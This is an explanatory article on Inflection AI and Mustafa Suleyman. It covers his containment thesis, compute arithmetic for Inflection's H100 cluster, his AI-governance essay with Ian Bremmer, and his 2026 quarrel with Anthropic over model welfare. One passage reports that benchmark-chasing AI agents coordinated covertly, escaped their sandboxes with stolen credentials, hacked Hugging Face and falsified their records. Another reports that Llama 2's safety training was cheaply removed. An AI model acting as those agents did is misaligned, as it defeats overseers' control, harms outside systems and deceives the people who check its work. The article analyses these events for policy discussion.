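# Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and the AI Debate of Mid-August 2023

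## Inflection AI and the newsletter of 17 August 2023

Inflection AI is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, best known for a chatbot named Pi. From mid-2023 until March 2024 it was among the best-funded AI laboratories in the world. During part of that time its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, warned that AI could destabilise governments and asked them to regulate it, while his company assembled one of the largest collections of AI chips anywhere. His book on the subject, *The Coming Wave*, came out in September 2023. In the weeks before, people who follow AI risk closely were trying to work out what kind of company Inflection was and how far to trust Suleyman.

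One of them was Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering who writes a weekly newsletter on AI. He covers the week's news item by item, from new products and lost jobs to regulation and the chance that AI will kill everyone, which he thinks is real. He quotes people at length and argues with them. Mowshowitz's *AI #25* (2023), the issue of 17 August, had the subtitle "Inflection Point" because its main policy item was Inflection and Suleyman's call for regulation. The subtitle was a pun, and Mowshowitz summed up the week itself as "more of the same".

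Pi runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a large body of writing and can then converse, summarise and answer questions. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Developers measure the total computation used in training, or compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the speed of their chips in FLOP/s (operations per second). Much of the confusion about Inflection came from mixing up the two. The leading chip of 2023 was Nvidia's H100. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and the leading example in August 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4.

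People who worry about such models distinguish misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, from misalignment, where the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, whoever holds it. Alignment is the work of getting it to pursue the aims they did intend. They also worry about proliferation, the spread of a powerful system to many holders. A system spreads most quickly when its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run or change the model. Such a model has open weights, though writers in 2023 usually said "open source". Suleyman worried mostly about misuse and proliferation, and he called keeping a technology under control "containment".

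### Suleyman and his company

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline and then worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose podcast interviewed him in September 2023. In 2010 he co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind with his childhood friend Demis Hassabis. Google bought it in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work until 2019 and then took a policy job at Google. The Economic Club of New York (2023) gave his title there as Vice President of AI Products and AI Policy.

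At both companies he tried to set up outside oversight of the work, and by his own account he mostly failed. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Later Suleyman and his colleagues spent two years setting up a Google ethics board of nine independent members, who would have had no power to block a technology. The board lasted about a week. Protesters campaigned against one appointee, who was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Other members resigned, and Google abandoned the board. The parent company then dropped a plan to spin DeepMind out as a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Suleyman told the 80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin "I'm really stuck" when asked what a realistic next step might be.

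Suleyman left Google in 2022. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), records that he founded Inflection that March with Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Inflection released Pi in May 2023 as a free companion with a warm manner, designed to be more a confidant and sounding board than a search engine.

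On 29 June 2023 Inflection announced it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. This brought its total to $1.525 billion, or about $38 million for each of its roughly 40 employees. Part of the new money was cloud credit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*. Inflection planned to spend the new funding on a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, built with the cloud provider CoreWeave, and described the cluster as the largest for AI in the world.

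The following month Inflection joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models' security, to guard against theft by their own staff, and to make it easier for third parties to find and report flaws. The testing includes red teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail.

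### A major laboratory with little safety work?

On 9 August 2023 Nikola Jurkovic argued on the forum LessWrong that Inflection belonged in the same class as OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Jurkovic's *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* (2023) based this argument largely on the company's money, chips and plans. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Investors valued Inflection at $4 billion, about the same as Anthropic. Its first model, Inflection-1, had benchmark scores close to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and Jurkovic expected the company to finish a model like GPT-4 by the end of the year.

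He found much less on safety. The company's safety page had no mention of catastrophic or existential risk. Of the roughly 40 employees he could find on LinkedIn, none listed AI safety as their work at Inflection. He guessed that fewer than five people worked on it.

LinkedIn profiles are weak evidence at a firm this small, where the people who train a model may well also tune its behaviour. Jurkovic recognised the problem and suspected that most of the safety staff either called themselves "technical staff" or had no profile. Four people would also have been a tenth of the company. The safety page is stronger evidence because Inflection chose what to put on it. However, Suleyman had personally signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

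Mowshowitz took up the comparison with Anthropic's funding. He thought Inflection was not even hiring the people it would need for everyday safety, such as keeping a chatbot from giving harmful answers. He also doubted that its model matched GPT-3.5, but gave no reason. A commenter under Jurkovic's post based the same doubt on Inflection's technical paper, which was very short and consisted mostly of condensed benchmark results with a few paragraphs of explanation.

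Later evidence counts against that doubt. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reports that Inflection-1 reached about 72% of GPT-4's average performance with about 4% of the training compute. Those are the company's own figures, but the CMA, which had read internal documents and questioned competitors, found that by March 2024 Pi was broadly comparable with many rival chatbots in general intelligence and accuracy.

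Suleyman told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that safety was Inflection's "number one priority" and that the company had deliberately made Pi narrow. He said that Pi did not write code, that outside developers could not build on it, and that none of the known tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules worked on it. He invited anyone who found one that did to send it to him on Twitter. He also said Inflection was not trying to build AGI and was not working on models that act autonomously or improve themselves.

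Keeping a product narrow limits its misuse, but outsiders could infer little from that about the much larger models Inflection planned to train. Suleyman's answers did not refute Jurkovic's main point about those models: the company used the same alignment methods as everyone else, had published nothing on them, and would add people for wider safety work "once we're a little bit bigger". Mowshowitz and Jurkovic could not know how many people did safety work, and neither showed that Pi was unsafe, but they were right that Inflection had given the public no plan for more dangerous models.

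### What 22,000 chips could train

How much this mattered depended on how large those models would be. Jurkovic estimated the speed of Inflection's existing cluster in three ways. First, he multiplied its roughly 3,600 H100s by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each, which gave 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Second, he worked back from a claim that a cluster three times the size could train GPT-4 in four months, which gave 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Third, he used a public speed test in which Inflection had trained a version of GPT-3 to a set score in 11 minutes. Assuming this took as much computation as training GPT-2, the speed was 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

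The highest of these figures is more than fifty times the lowest, mostly because Jurkovic assumed an H100 was ten times faster than it is. A commenter pointed out that the chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less. Chips also spend much of a training run waiting for data, so developers get perhaps 40% of the rated speed. With both corrections, the estimate from the chip count falls to about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The other two figures already reflect actual rather than rated speed, and all three now lie within a factor of four. The estimate from the speed test is the least reliable, because the test uses only 0.4% of its dataset and the match with GPT-2 was a guess.

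The same arithmetic works for the full cluster:

22,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The research group Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by the cluster's speed gives about 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days. The table shows the same calculation for larger runs. It uses Inflection's later figure of 4% for Inflection-1 and Suleyman's remark to Wiblin that GPT-4 took five times the compute of GPT-3.5.

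| Training run | Total compute (FLOP) | Time on the full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The size of GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 28 days |
| 100 times Inflection-1 | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 16 weeks |
| 10 times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 months |
| 100 times GPT-3.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 18 months |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 7½ years |

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection's models would be 100 times larger than "the current frontier models" within 18 months. If he meant GPT-4, the cluster was too small. Running every chip for 18 months on a single training run, with none set aside for answering Pi's users, would provide about 20 times GPT-4's training compute. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at twice the speed, would raise that to 40 times. He may have meant GPT-3.5 or Inflection's own first model, since the cluster could provide almost exactly 100 times the compute of the former and easily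 more than 100 times that of the latter. He may also have expected to get more chips.

The monthly rate he gave was also too slow for his timetable. He said that 6,000 H100s were already running, that the company was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, and that all 22,000 would be working by December. At that pace, it would have had between 9,000 and 14,000 by then.

In a better-known remark, which Tom's Hardware repeated, Suleyman told Reuters that the planned cluster amounted to roughly "three times more compute" than the whole training of GPT-4 had taken. This remark has a different fault, because it compares a cluster's speed with the total computation used in a training run. One of Jurkovic's readers compared the mistake to confusing watts with watt-hours. Any cluster will reach three times GPT-4's total if it runs for long enough, and this one would have needed about 12 weeks. Suleyman probably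 meant the sensible but much smaller claim that his cluster would be three times as fast as the one OpenAI had used, and could therefore repeat the GPT-4 run in a third of the time.

### The break-up

The largest training runs Inflection later disclosed were smaller than GPT-4's. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), published on 22 November, described a model trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The company called the model the second most capable language model in the world, mentioned a safety team without giving its size, and invited recruits to join "as we scale 100x from here". A run using 100 times Inflection-2's compute would have taken the full cluster more than three and a half years.

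Inflection AI released Inflection-2.5 on 7 March 2024 and reported that it reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Simon Willison wrote in a blog post, also titled *Inflection-2.5*, that he had not known GPT-4's compute was public knowledge. It had not been made public, so the 40% figure rests on an estimate. Pi by then had six million monthly users and could now help them write code. Six months earlier, Suleyman had listed not writing code among the limits that made Pi safe.

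Twelve days later, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were leaving to start Microsoft AI, a new division for Microsoft's consumer products. Sean White became chief executive, and Inflection turned to selling customised models to businesses. It would also open its model to outside developers, which removed another of the limits Suleyman had cited.

Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, according to the CMA. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. The CMA blacked out the sums in its published decision, but Reuters reported a licence fee of about $650 million.

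Microsoft had not bought the company, so the CMA first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. In September 2024 it ruled that it was, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business if they let the same work continue under a new owner, and here they did. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits and had barely grown, while many rivals were growing fast. Competitors could copy its features if users came to want them, and none of the potential business customers the CMA heard from saw anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than established ones.

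Jurkovic withdrew his claim in April 2024, adding a note that after the break-up he no longer thought Inflection was on track to be a major laboratory. He had been right about the company's money and the chips it had on order, but these did not hold it together once its staff had somewhere better to go.

Inflection stayed in business. In August 2024 it capped free use of Pi to save on computing costs, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). In March 2025, Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) still described a company built around business customers. Inflection has since returned to consumer products. In July 2026 it launched Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers, and an updated Pi that handles reminders, to-do lists and shopping (Inflection AI,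 2026). Both run on what the company calls "custom fine-tuned models", meaning existing models it has trained further for its own purposes.

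## Containment and the spread of powerful AI

Much of *The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, is about why technologies like the one Inflection was building are so hard to contain. They define containment as the ability to limit, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage from the laboratory to everyday use. To achieve this, Suleyman calls for "an overarching lock uniting cutting-edge engineering, ethical values, and government regulation", in a line quoted in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*.

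Suleyman distinguished containment from alignment most clearly in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he explained "contain" as "secure and control" and "align" as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. If a system is contained, people could stop it before it did much damage, even if its aims were terrible. An aligned system would not need stopping, but a thief could copy it and retrain it for other ends. Someone who worries mainly about misuse and proliferation will therefore think first of containment, as Suleyman did.

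### The argument of the book

The argument starts from history. Useful technologies become cheaper and spread, and rulers who tried to keep them out usually only delayed them. Nuclear weapons are the closest to an exception, but nine countries have them.

Suleyman and Bhaskar think AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) will be harder to contain than most technologies because of four features. They are asymmetric, so a small group can do disproportionate harm. They evolve faster than rules can. They have so many uses that nobody can ban the dangerous ones without losing good ones. And they can be autonomous, acting without a person directing each step. Almost everyone involved also has a reason to build them. Governments fear their rivals, companies want profits and researchers want to publish. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that "the entire ecosystem of creation defaults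 to production."

This leaves states with a dilemma. If they let the technologies spread, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe, but if they watch everyone closely enough to prevent one, they become oppressive.

The history gives too little support for the claim that spread leads to catastrophe. Wide access also helps defenders, so the argument holds only where attackers gain more. That is plausible for engineered viruses, which spread by themselves while a vaccine takes months. It is less clear for software, where a tool that finds a flaw also lets the owner fix it. If everyone has such strong incentives to build, as the argument assumes, it is also hard to see who would accept limits. Suleyman and Bhaskar reply that containment must be possible, given the alternatives. The alternatives are a good reason to attempt containment, but they don't show that it will work.

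Their programme has ten steps:

1. Safety: a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to make the technologies technically safer.
2. Audits: developers open their systems to outside testing.
3. Choke points: governments use the few suppliers of advanced chips to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: people who worry about the technology help to build it.
5. Businesses: companies take legal forms that commit them to a social purpose as well as to profit.
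6. Governments: states build up their own expertise and license the most powerful systems.
7. Alliances: countries agree treaties.
8. Culture: engineers report failures openly and learn from one another's.
9. Movements: the public presses for change.
10. The narrow path: societies keep all of this going at once, indefinitely, without tipping into catastrophe or oppression.

Suleyman had already tried some of these steps. His attempts at outside oversight failed at both DeepMind and Google. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, the kind of company step five calls for, but most of its staff still left for Microsoft six months after the book came out.

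Suleyman cited aircraft as an example of successful containment, telling Axios that strict licensing has made them "unbelievably safe". The comparison suits the training of frontier models, which needs thousands of chips that an inspector could count, much better than it suits a model whose weights are already public. An airliner is large and expensive, few companies can make one, and everyone notices when it crashes, none of which is true of a copied file.

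### Open models

In August 2023 Suleyman posted a short version of the argument online. He wrote that the century would depend on people's ability to "collectively say NO to certain technologies", even though openness and peer criticism had driven science until then. He warned that "naïve open source", if left unchecked, would "almost certainly cause catastrophe" in 20 years' time.

The post angered people who work on open models, and when 80,000 Hours interviewed Suleyman a few weeks later, he conceded much of what they had said. He agreed that open source had been "the engine of progress in the past". He also thought open releases were the easiest way to persuade sceptics that AI mattered, because people could try the models. Someone had compared restricting open models to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, and Suleyman called this "absolutely spot on". He offered no method for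 restricting them and said only that people had to discuss the issue.

His main defence was that he had meant future models, 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023. He also expected developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, which would put the first dangerous generation at about 2026 rather than 2043. The two dates are compatible if he meant that the danger would begin early and make a catastrophe nearly certain by the end of the 20 years, but he did not explain that in the post.

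Suleyman was relaxed about existing models. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that July, and he saw no material increase in the risk of catastrophe. He judged a model by what it added to the risks people already faced, given how much dangerous information anyone could find on the web, and by that test he thought it was good that Llama 2 was out. Wiblin agreed but worried about the precedent, and said restrictions had to start early, in anticipation of stronger models. Suleyman called that "totally correct".

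Wiblin suggested that anyone with a model's weights could easily strip out its training to refuse criminal requests. Suleyman thought this was "pretty hard" and needed real expertise, and Wiblin backed down, but later work supported his original claim. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2's largest chat model on a single GPU for less than $200. This result does not undermine Suleyman's other suggestion, that developers keep knowledge about weapons out of the training data, because retraining a model to comply does not give it knowledge it never had.

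Limits on open models would protect Inflection, which had just raised $1.3 billion to build a closed one. Mowshowitz thought Suleyman was much more likely to be promoting his own interests than OpenAI or Anthropic were when they made similar statements. Suleyman admitted to Wiblin that he had "a total conflict of interest", but said he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the case. Wiblin, who had no AI company, then made it himself. The conflict is a reason to discount Suleyman's confidence, but not the argument itself, and his praise for Llama 2 had no obvious benefit for Inflection.

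Suleyman also predicted that open models would "consistently stay two to three years behind the frontier" for at least five years. In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. He thought American export controls had slowed China's training by 30% to 50%, and that denying China Nvidia's next generation of chips would make it very difficult for the country to catch up. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, which counts against that prediction.

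The smaller gap matters for containment because it gives governments less warning. With two or three years, a government could see what a frontier model did while only a few companies had it, and pass a law before anyone could download its equal. A few months is not enough time for most legislatures to hold hearings.

Suleyman told Wiblin he feared that open models would give small groups or even individuals "state-like powers". Closing the weights would make that harder but not impossible, because criminals could still buy or steal access to a model that runs on a company's servers. But the company can cut them off once it notices, which no one can do once people have downloaded the weights.

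### Dangerous in anyone's hands

Suleyman focused on who would hold a powerful system and what they would do with it. Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that a system might be dangerous whoever held it, even a careful laboratory that never released it. He said this possibility did "not seem to be considered at all" in the essay Suleyman had just written for *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Mowshowitz took even the word "containment" as a hint that Suleyman had deliberately left out the difficulties of alignment, but he withheld final judgement until the book appeared.

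Mowshowitz's "at all" was too strong. Bremmer and Suleyman twice mention AI beyond human control, and Suleyman had signed the statement on extinction risk that May. His book later had technical safety as its first step. But Mowshowitz was right about the emphasis, as the interview with 80,000 Hours showed.

Suleyman told Wiblin that misuse was the near-term problem. He saw no evidence that a runaway model would force developers to slow down, and he stood by "a decade timeframe" for that. He used ten years to mean the medium term, which he considered too far off to predict well, and he put a "nontrivial percentage" on some existential threat arising in that period. He named two capabilities that would bring the date forward: autonomy, where developers design a model to set its own goals and use tools without oversight, and recursive self-improvement, where a model rewrites its own code or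 retrains itself. But he called the idea of a model that gets out of the box and deceives people "the wrong metaphor" and a distraction. He was encouraged that larger models had proved easier to align.

At the end, Wiblin pressed Suleyman on whether misalignment was urgent now, given that it might be a serious problem in ten years and was hard to solve. Suleyman agreed "100%" and said the field needed ten times more people working on it. His earlier remarks had been about tactics. For years he had watched officials lose interest when people raised superintelligence or the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, while national security people listened at once when he talked about bad actors.

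Part of the dispute was about what to say to governments, but the rest was substantive and bore on what Inflection was doing. Wiblin asked whether a company with one of the world's largest clusters was speeding up the race its chief executive feared. Suleyman answered that the main threat to states was the proliferation of power, that training a larger chatbot was not dangerous, and that others would build the models anyway. If Mowshowitz was right, the first two answers fail, because a laboratory can create the danger before anything has spread. Every laboratory can make the third argument, and if they all act on it, none will slow down.

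Suleyman's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) describes events that year that tested the disagreement. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to get the highest score they could on a benchmark, each supposedly sealed in its own container. The agents built a message board inside an internal software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. Using stolen credentials and a flaw unknown to the software's makers, they broke out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, looking for ways to do better on the benchmark. They falsified their records to hide what they had done. Suleyman wrote that they could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice".

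No criminal had directed these agents, and nobody had leaked their weights. Their behavior was a small-scale case of what Mowshowitz had warned about, three years into Suleyman's ten-year timetable. That timetable still stands because the agents did not pose an existential threat, and Suleyman was right to name autonomy as a capability to watch. But "escape" and "deception" fairly described what the agents did, and greater scale had not solved alignment.

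### From Inflection to superintelligence

In 2023 Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection was "not trying to build a superintelligence", but in November 2025 he announced that he would lead a team at Microsoft to build one. He called the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people, stays under their control and has limited autonomy. He expected it to come as a series of systems for particular fields, which he thought would be easier to contain and align than one system that could do everything. His example was MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% at best for doctors.

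In the same essay he discussed the danger he had once considered a distraction. He wrote that nobody knew what might emerge from autonomous systems that kept improving themselves. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to contain and align them "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and he said he had met no one with a reassuring account of how to do it.

Staying narrow is a sensible response to that, but it isn't clear that Microsoft plans to do so. Alongside a diagnostic system, which is narrow, Suleyman listed an "AI companion for everyone" that would help people learn, work and cope, which is about as general as a product can be. Microsoft now also offers a coding agent, although Suleyman had once kept coding out of Pi.

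On 14 September 2026 his division published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) and asked the public for comments. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The last rule is aimed at systems that will do anything to complete a task, as the agents chasing a benchmark score did.

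The code is meant for containment, but by Suleyman's own definitions a rule against resisting shutdown concerns alignment. Although engineers can build an off switch, a written rule does not ensure that a capable model will not tamper with the switch, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

Suleyman also called on laboratories to coordinate, which he defined as disclosing "how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that he would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other companies were discussing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just promised independent evaluators permanent access inside his company. Suleyman replied that the industry had proposed this for years and still had to find a neutral party, decide what the evaluators would do, set a date and settle the details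 with regulators. When Herrera raised an estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, Suleyman called it "not really a helpful frame", although he had volunteered his own estimate of a "nontrivial percentage" three years earlier.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

Two days after the code came out, Suleyman attacked the way Anthropic trains its model, Claude. He had been building up to this for a year. In an August 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that developers should make AI that presents itself only as AI and never claims to have feelings. The following June he criticised Anthropic directly, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026).

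His target was Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic wrote for the model and uses in training it. Anthropic states there that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman gave three objections:

- The reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on its own uncertainty, and when Claude then expresses uncertainty, people take that as a sign of an inner life.
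- Anthropic encourages human-like traits, so Claude will present itself as having a self whose wellbeing deserves protection.
- Consciousness probably depends on biology, and there is no evidence that any AI has it.

From these he concluded that controlling something more intelligent than humanity is hard enough, and that controlling something that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

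His best point is about circularity. If a company trains a model to say it may be conscious, the model's statement is not evidence that it is. The same holds for a model trained to deny it, so Microsoft's approach would not produce better evidence. Anthropic's case also does not depend on what Claude says. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* cites a report in which outside experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, thought AI systems might be conscious or highly agentic in the near future and might then deserve moral consideration. Anthropic somewhat weakened its position when it retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, by interviewing the model about its preferences and giving it a blog because it had asked to keep sharing its thoughts.

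Suleyman claimed more about consciousness than his evidence allowed. He opened with "AIs are not conscious" and later granted that the science is not settled. The view that they are "very likely not" conscious is defensible, but it leaves room for the caution he was attacking.

The argument about control is the one that matters for containment, and it is mostly conjecture. Suleyman told the story of the escaped agents and asked readers to imagine that they had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. Such a belief might well have made things worse, but by his own account the agents did everything in pursuit of a score, without it. The case is therefore more relevant to training agents to succeed at any cost than to model welfare.

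The two companies are also closer on shutdown than the essay suggests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that Suleyman objected to a line in the constitution inviting Claude to act as a "conscientious objector", a phrase he considered loaded. The line concerns refusing to help with a task, which a model can do while still letting people switch it off. The constitution's highest priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, including a decision by Anthropic to shut it down or retrain it.

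Suleyman again had an interest in the outcome. Microsoft invests in Anthropic and also pays for its models, and in June he had said the company wanted to "eliminate" that expense, Constantin noted. He has not softened since. He returned to the subject on a podcast covered in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reported on 1 December that he would oppose any similar welfare measures at Microsoft while he held his job.

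## The proposal to govern AI together with its makers

Suleyman did not think governments could enforce containment alone. In *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 August, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) proposed that states and AI companies should write the rules together. Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that technology companies now hold a kind of power that only states used to have. He calls the result a "technopolar" order.

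The paradox is that the qualities that make AI need rules, such as speed and ease of spread, also weaken the governments that would write those rules. *The Coming Wave* describes largely the same qualities. Governments legislate slowly, and the EU took a decade or more to regulate online platforms. Meanwhile, a few companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and only those companies understand the models at all well.

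To show the speed, the essay gives a striking figure: the leading models of 2023 used five billion times the computing power of those a decade earlier. Suleyman explained where it came from at a panel in late September 2023, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 had used two petaFLOP, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations:

2 × 10¹⁵ × 5 × 10⁹ = 10²⁵ FLOP

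That is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But the Atari player used little compute even for its time. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. From AlexNet to GPT-4, training compute grew about 40 million times, or between five and six times a year, compared with the essay's figure of ten. The argument still holds at the lower rate, because in the three years a legislature might take to pass a law, the compute used to train models would grow more than a hundred times.

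### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman called their remedy "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential regulation in finance. Macroprudential regulators look beyond the soundness of individual banks for ways that trouble at one could bring down the rest, and try to prevent them without stopping banks from lending. Technoprudentialism would similarly involve identifying the risks AI poses to global stability and reducing them without stifling innovation. One of their models was the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators.

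They set out five principles:

- **Precautionary:** regulators act before harm occurs, because some of it may be irreversible. Developers have to prove that a system is safe above "some reasonable threshold".
- **Agile:** regulators keep revising the rules as the technology changes.
- **Inclusive:** companies attend summits and sign agreements alongside states. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups also take part, but states keep a final veto.
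- **Impermeable:** the rules cover every country and every stage from making chips to using the finished product. Joining is easy and leaving is expensive.
- **Targeted:** regulators choose a tool for each risk, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement, and have direct access to important models so that they can audit them.

The burden of proof is the most demanding item on the list, and it was unclear how any developer could meet it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Suleyman again used aviation as an example, citing aircraft components with a failure rate of one in ten million, which everyone trusts though few people understand them in detail. He thought AI should meet that kind of standard, and that behaving reliably mattered more than being explainable. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objected that the specific techniques engineers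 use to make sure an autopilot behaves as expected don't work on deep learning systems. Without such techniques, a regulator who took the burden of proof literally would have to refuse every frontier model.

### Three new institutions

The first of the three regimes would establish facts through a global scientific body, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that would regularly assess what AI can do and what risks it poses. Suleyman went further in PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), an interview broadcast the day the essay came out. He wanted the body to have access to all the largest laboratories, audit their models and share the weaknesses it found with their competitors. He was describing an inspectorate, whereas the IPCC reviews published research and does not inspect anyone.

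The second regime would keep the United States and China from an all-out arms race. The two governments would agree on guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party", and inspectors would monitor advanced chips and data centres using methods from arms control. Bremmer and Suleyman thought both countries had an interest in slowing the spread of systems that could threaten any state's authority. Bremmer told PBS that it would probably take "a few slaps in the face", meaning crises caused by AI, before they recognised that interest.

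The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond when something went wrong. It would pool expertise, deal directly with the largest AI companies and stop them from moving to countries with weak rules. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The essay acknowledges that this means "some level of online censorship". It also suggests that the United States and China might cooperate on "interventionist cybertools" against proliferation. This presumably means hacking, but the essay doesn't specify the targets.

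Finance is a poor precedent for this board. The Financial Stability Board has no banks among its members and can only make recommendations. Financial rules have force because national authorities can take away a bank's licence. The power to take models down is also hard to reconcile with the essay's earlier admission that governments "can do little to stop the proliferation" of models once developers have trained them. The essay's example is Meta's first Llama model, which leaked within days.

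### Objections from people who wanted more

Mowshowitz read one of the essay's headings, "Too powerful to pause", as "essentially accepting defeat out of the gate". Under it, Bremmer and Suleyman explain that Washington and Beijing each see AI as a contest only one side can win, so a pause looks to them like unilateral disarmament. This is the two governments' view, and the essay goes on to propose joint limits. But Bremmer and Suleyman don't ask whether either government is right about the other, or how anyone might change its mind, and Mowshowitz was right to object to that. Suleyman was bolder in person, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that it would be better to go "a little slower" for the next five years or so, and perhaps to push for provable safety, though he said he held the idea lightly.

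Mowshowitz also found it unclear what the plan was supposed to prevent and what steps would prevent it. He was too harsh about the steps. He quoted the essay at length, but his extract on the United States and China leaves out the passage about monitoring chips and data centres. The essay also names licensing, safety testing, product approval and "know your customer" rules, which require sellers to check who is buying. However, it lists all four in a single sentence, without saying who would issue a licence, which test result would block a release or what the penalty for ignoring the rules would be.

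The criticism holds on the question of what to prevent. The essay lists dangers ranging from misinformation and lost jobs to engineered pathogens. It never defines an "extremely dangerous model", and officials can't order takedowns without a definition.

Mowshowitz's third objection was about consent. The plan seemed to need the voluntary agreement of every dangerous laboratory and of "every such lab that might form", which he thought much harder to get than agreement between countries. A state that signs a treaty can bind companies founded on its territory later, whereas a company can sign only for itself. He noticed that the proposal seemed to back away from relying on consent. It did give states the final veto, call for strict enforcement for some risks and warn against regulatory capture, where companies bend the rules to suit themselves. It also said that voluntary pledges, including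 the one Inflection had just made to the White House, were "no substitute" for binding law.

Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that because a company that accepts limits loses business to one that doesn't, even willing companies will cooperate only if they expect governments to punish the others, including any that moved "their thousand H100s to Thailand". The first step he proposed was to keep all future chips of that class in internationally monitored data centres. He argued that once everyone has the chips, governments can no longer enforce any later law.

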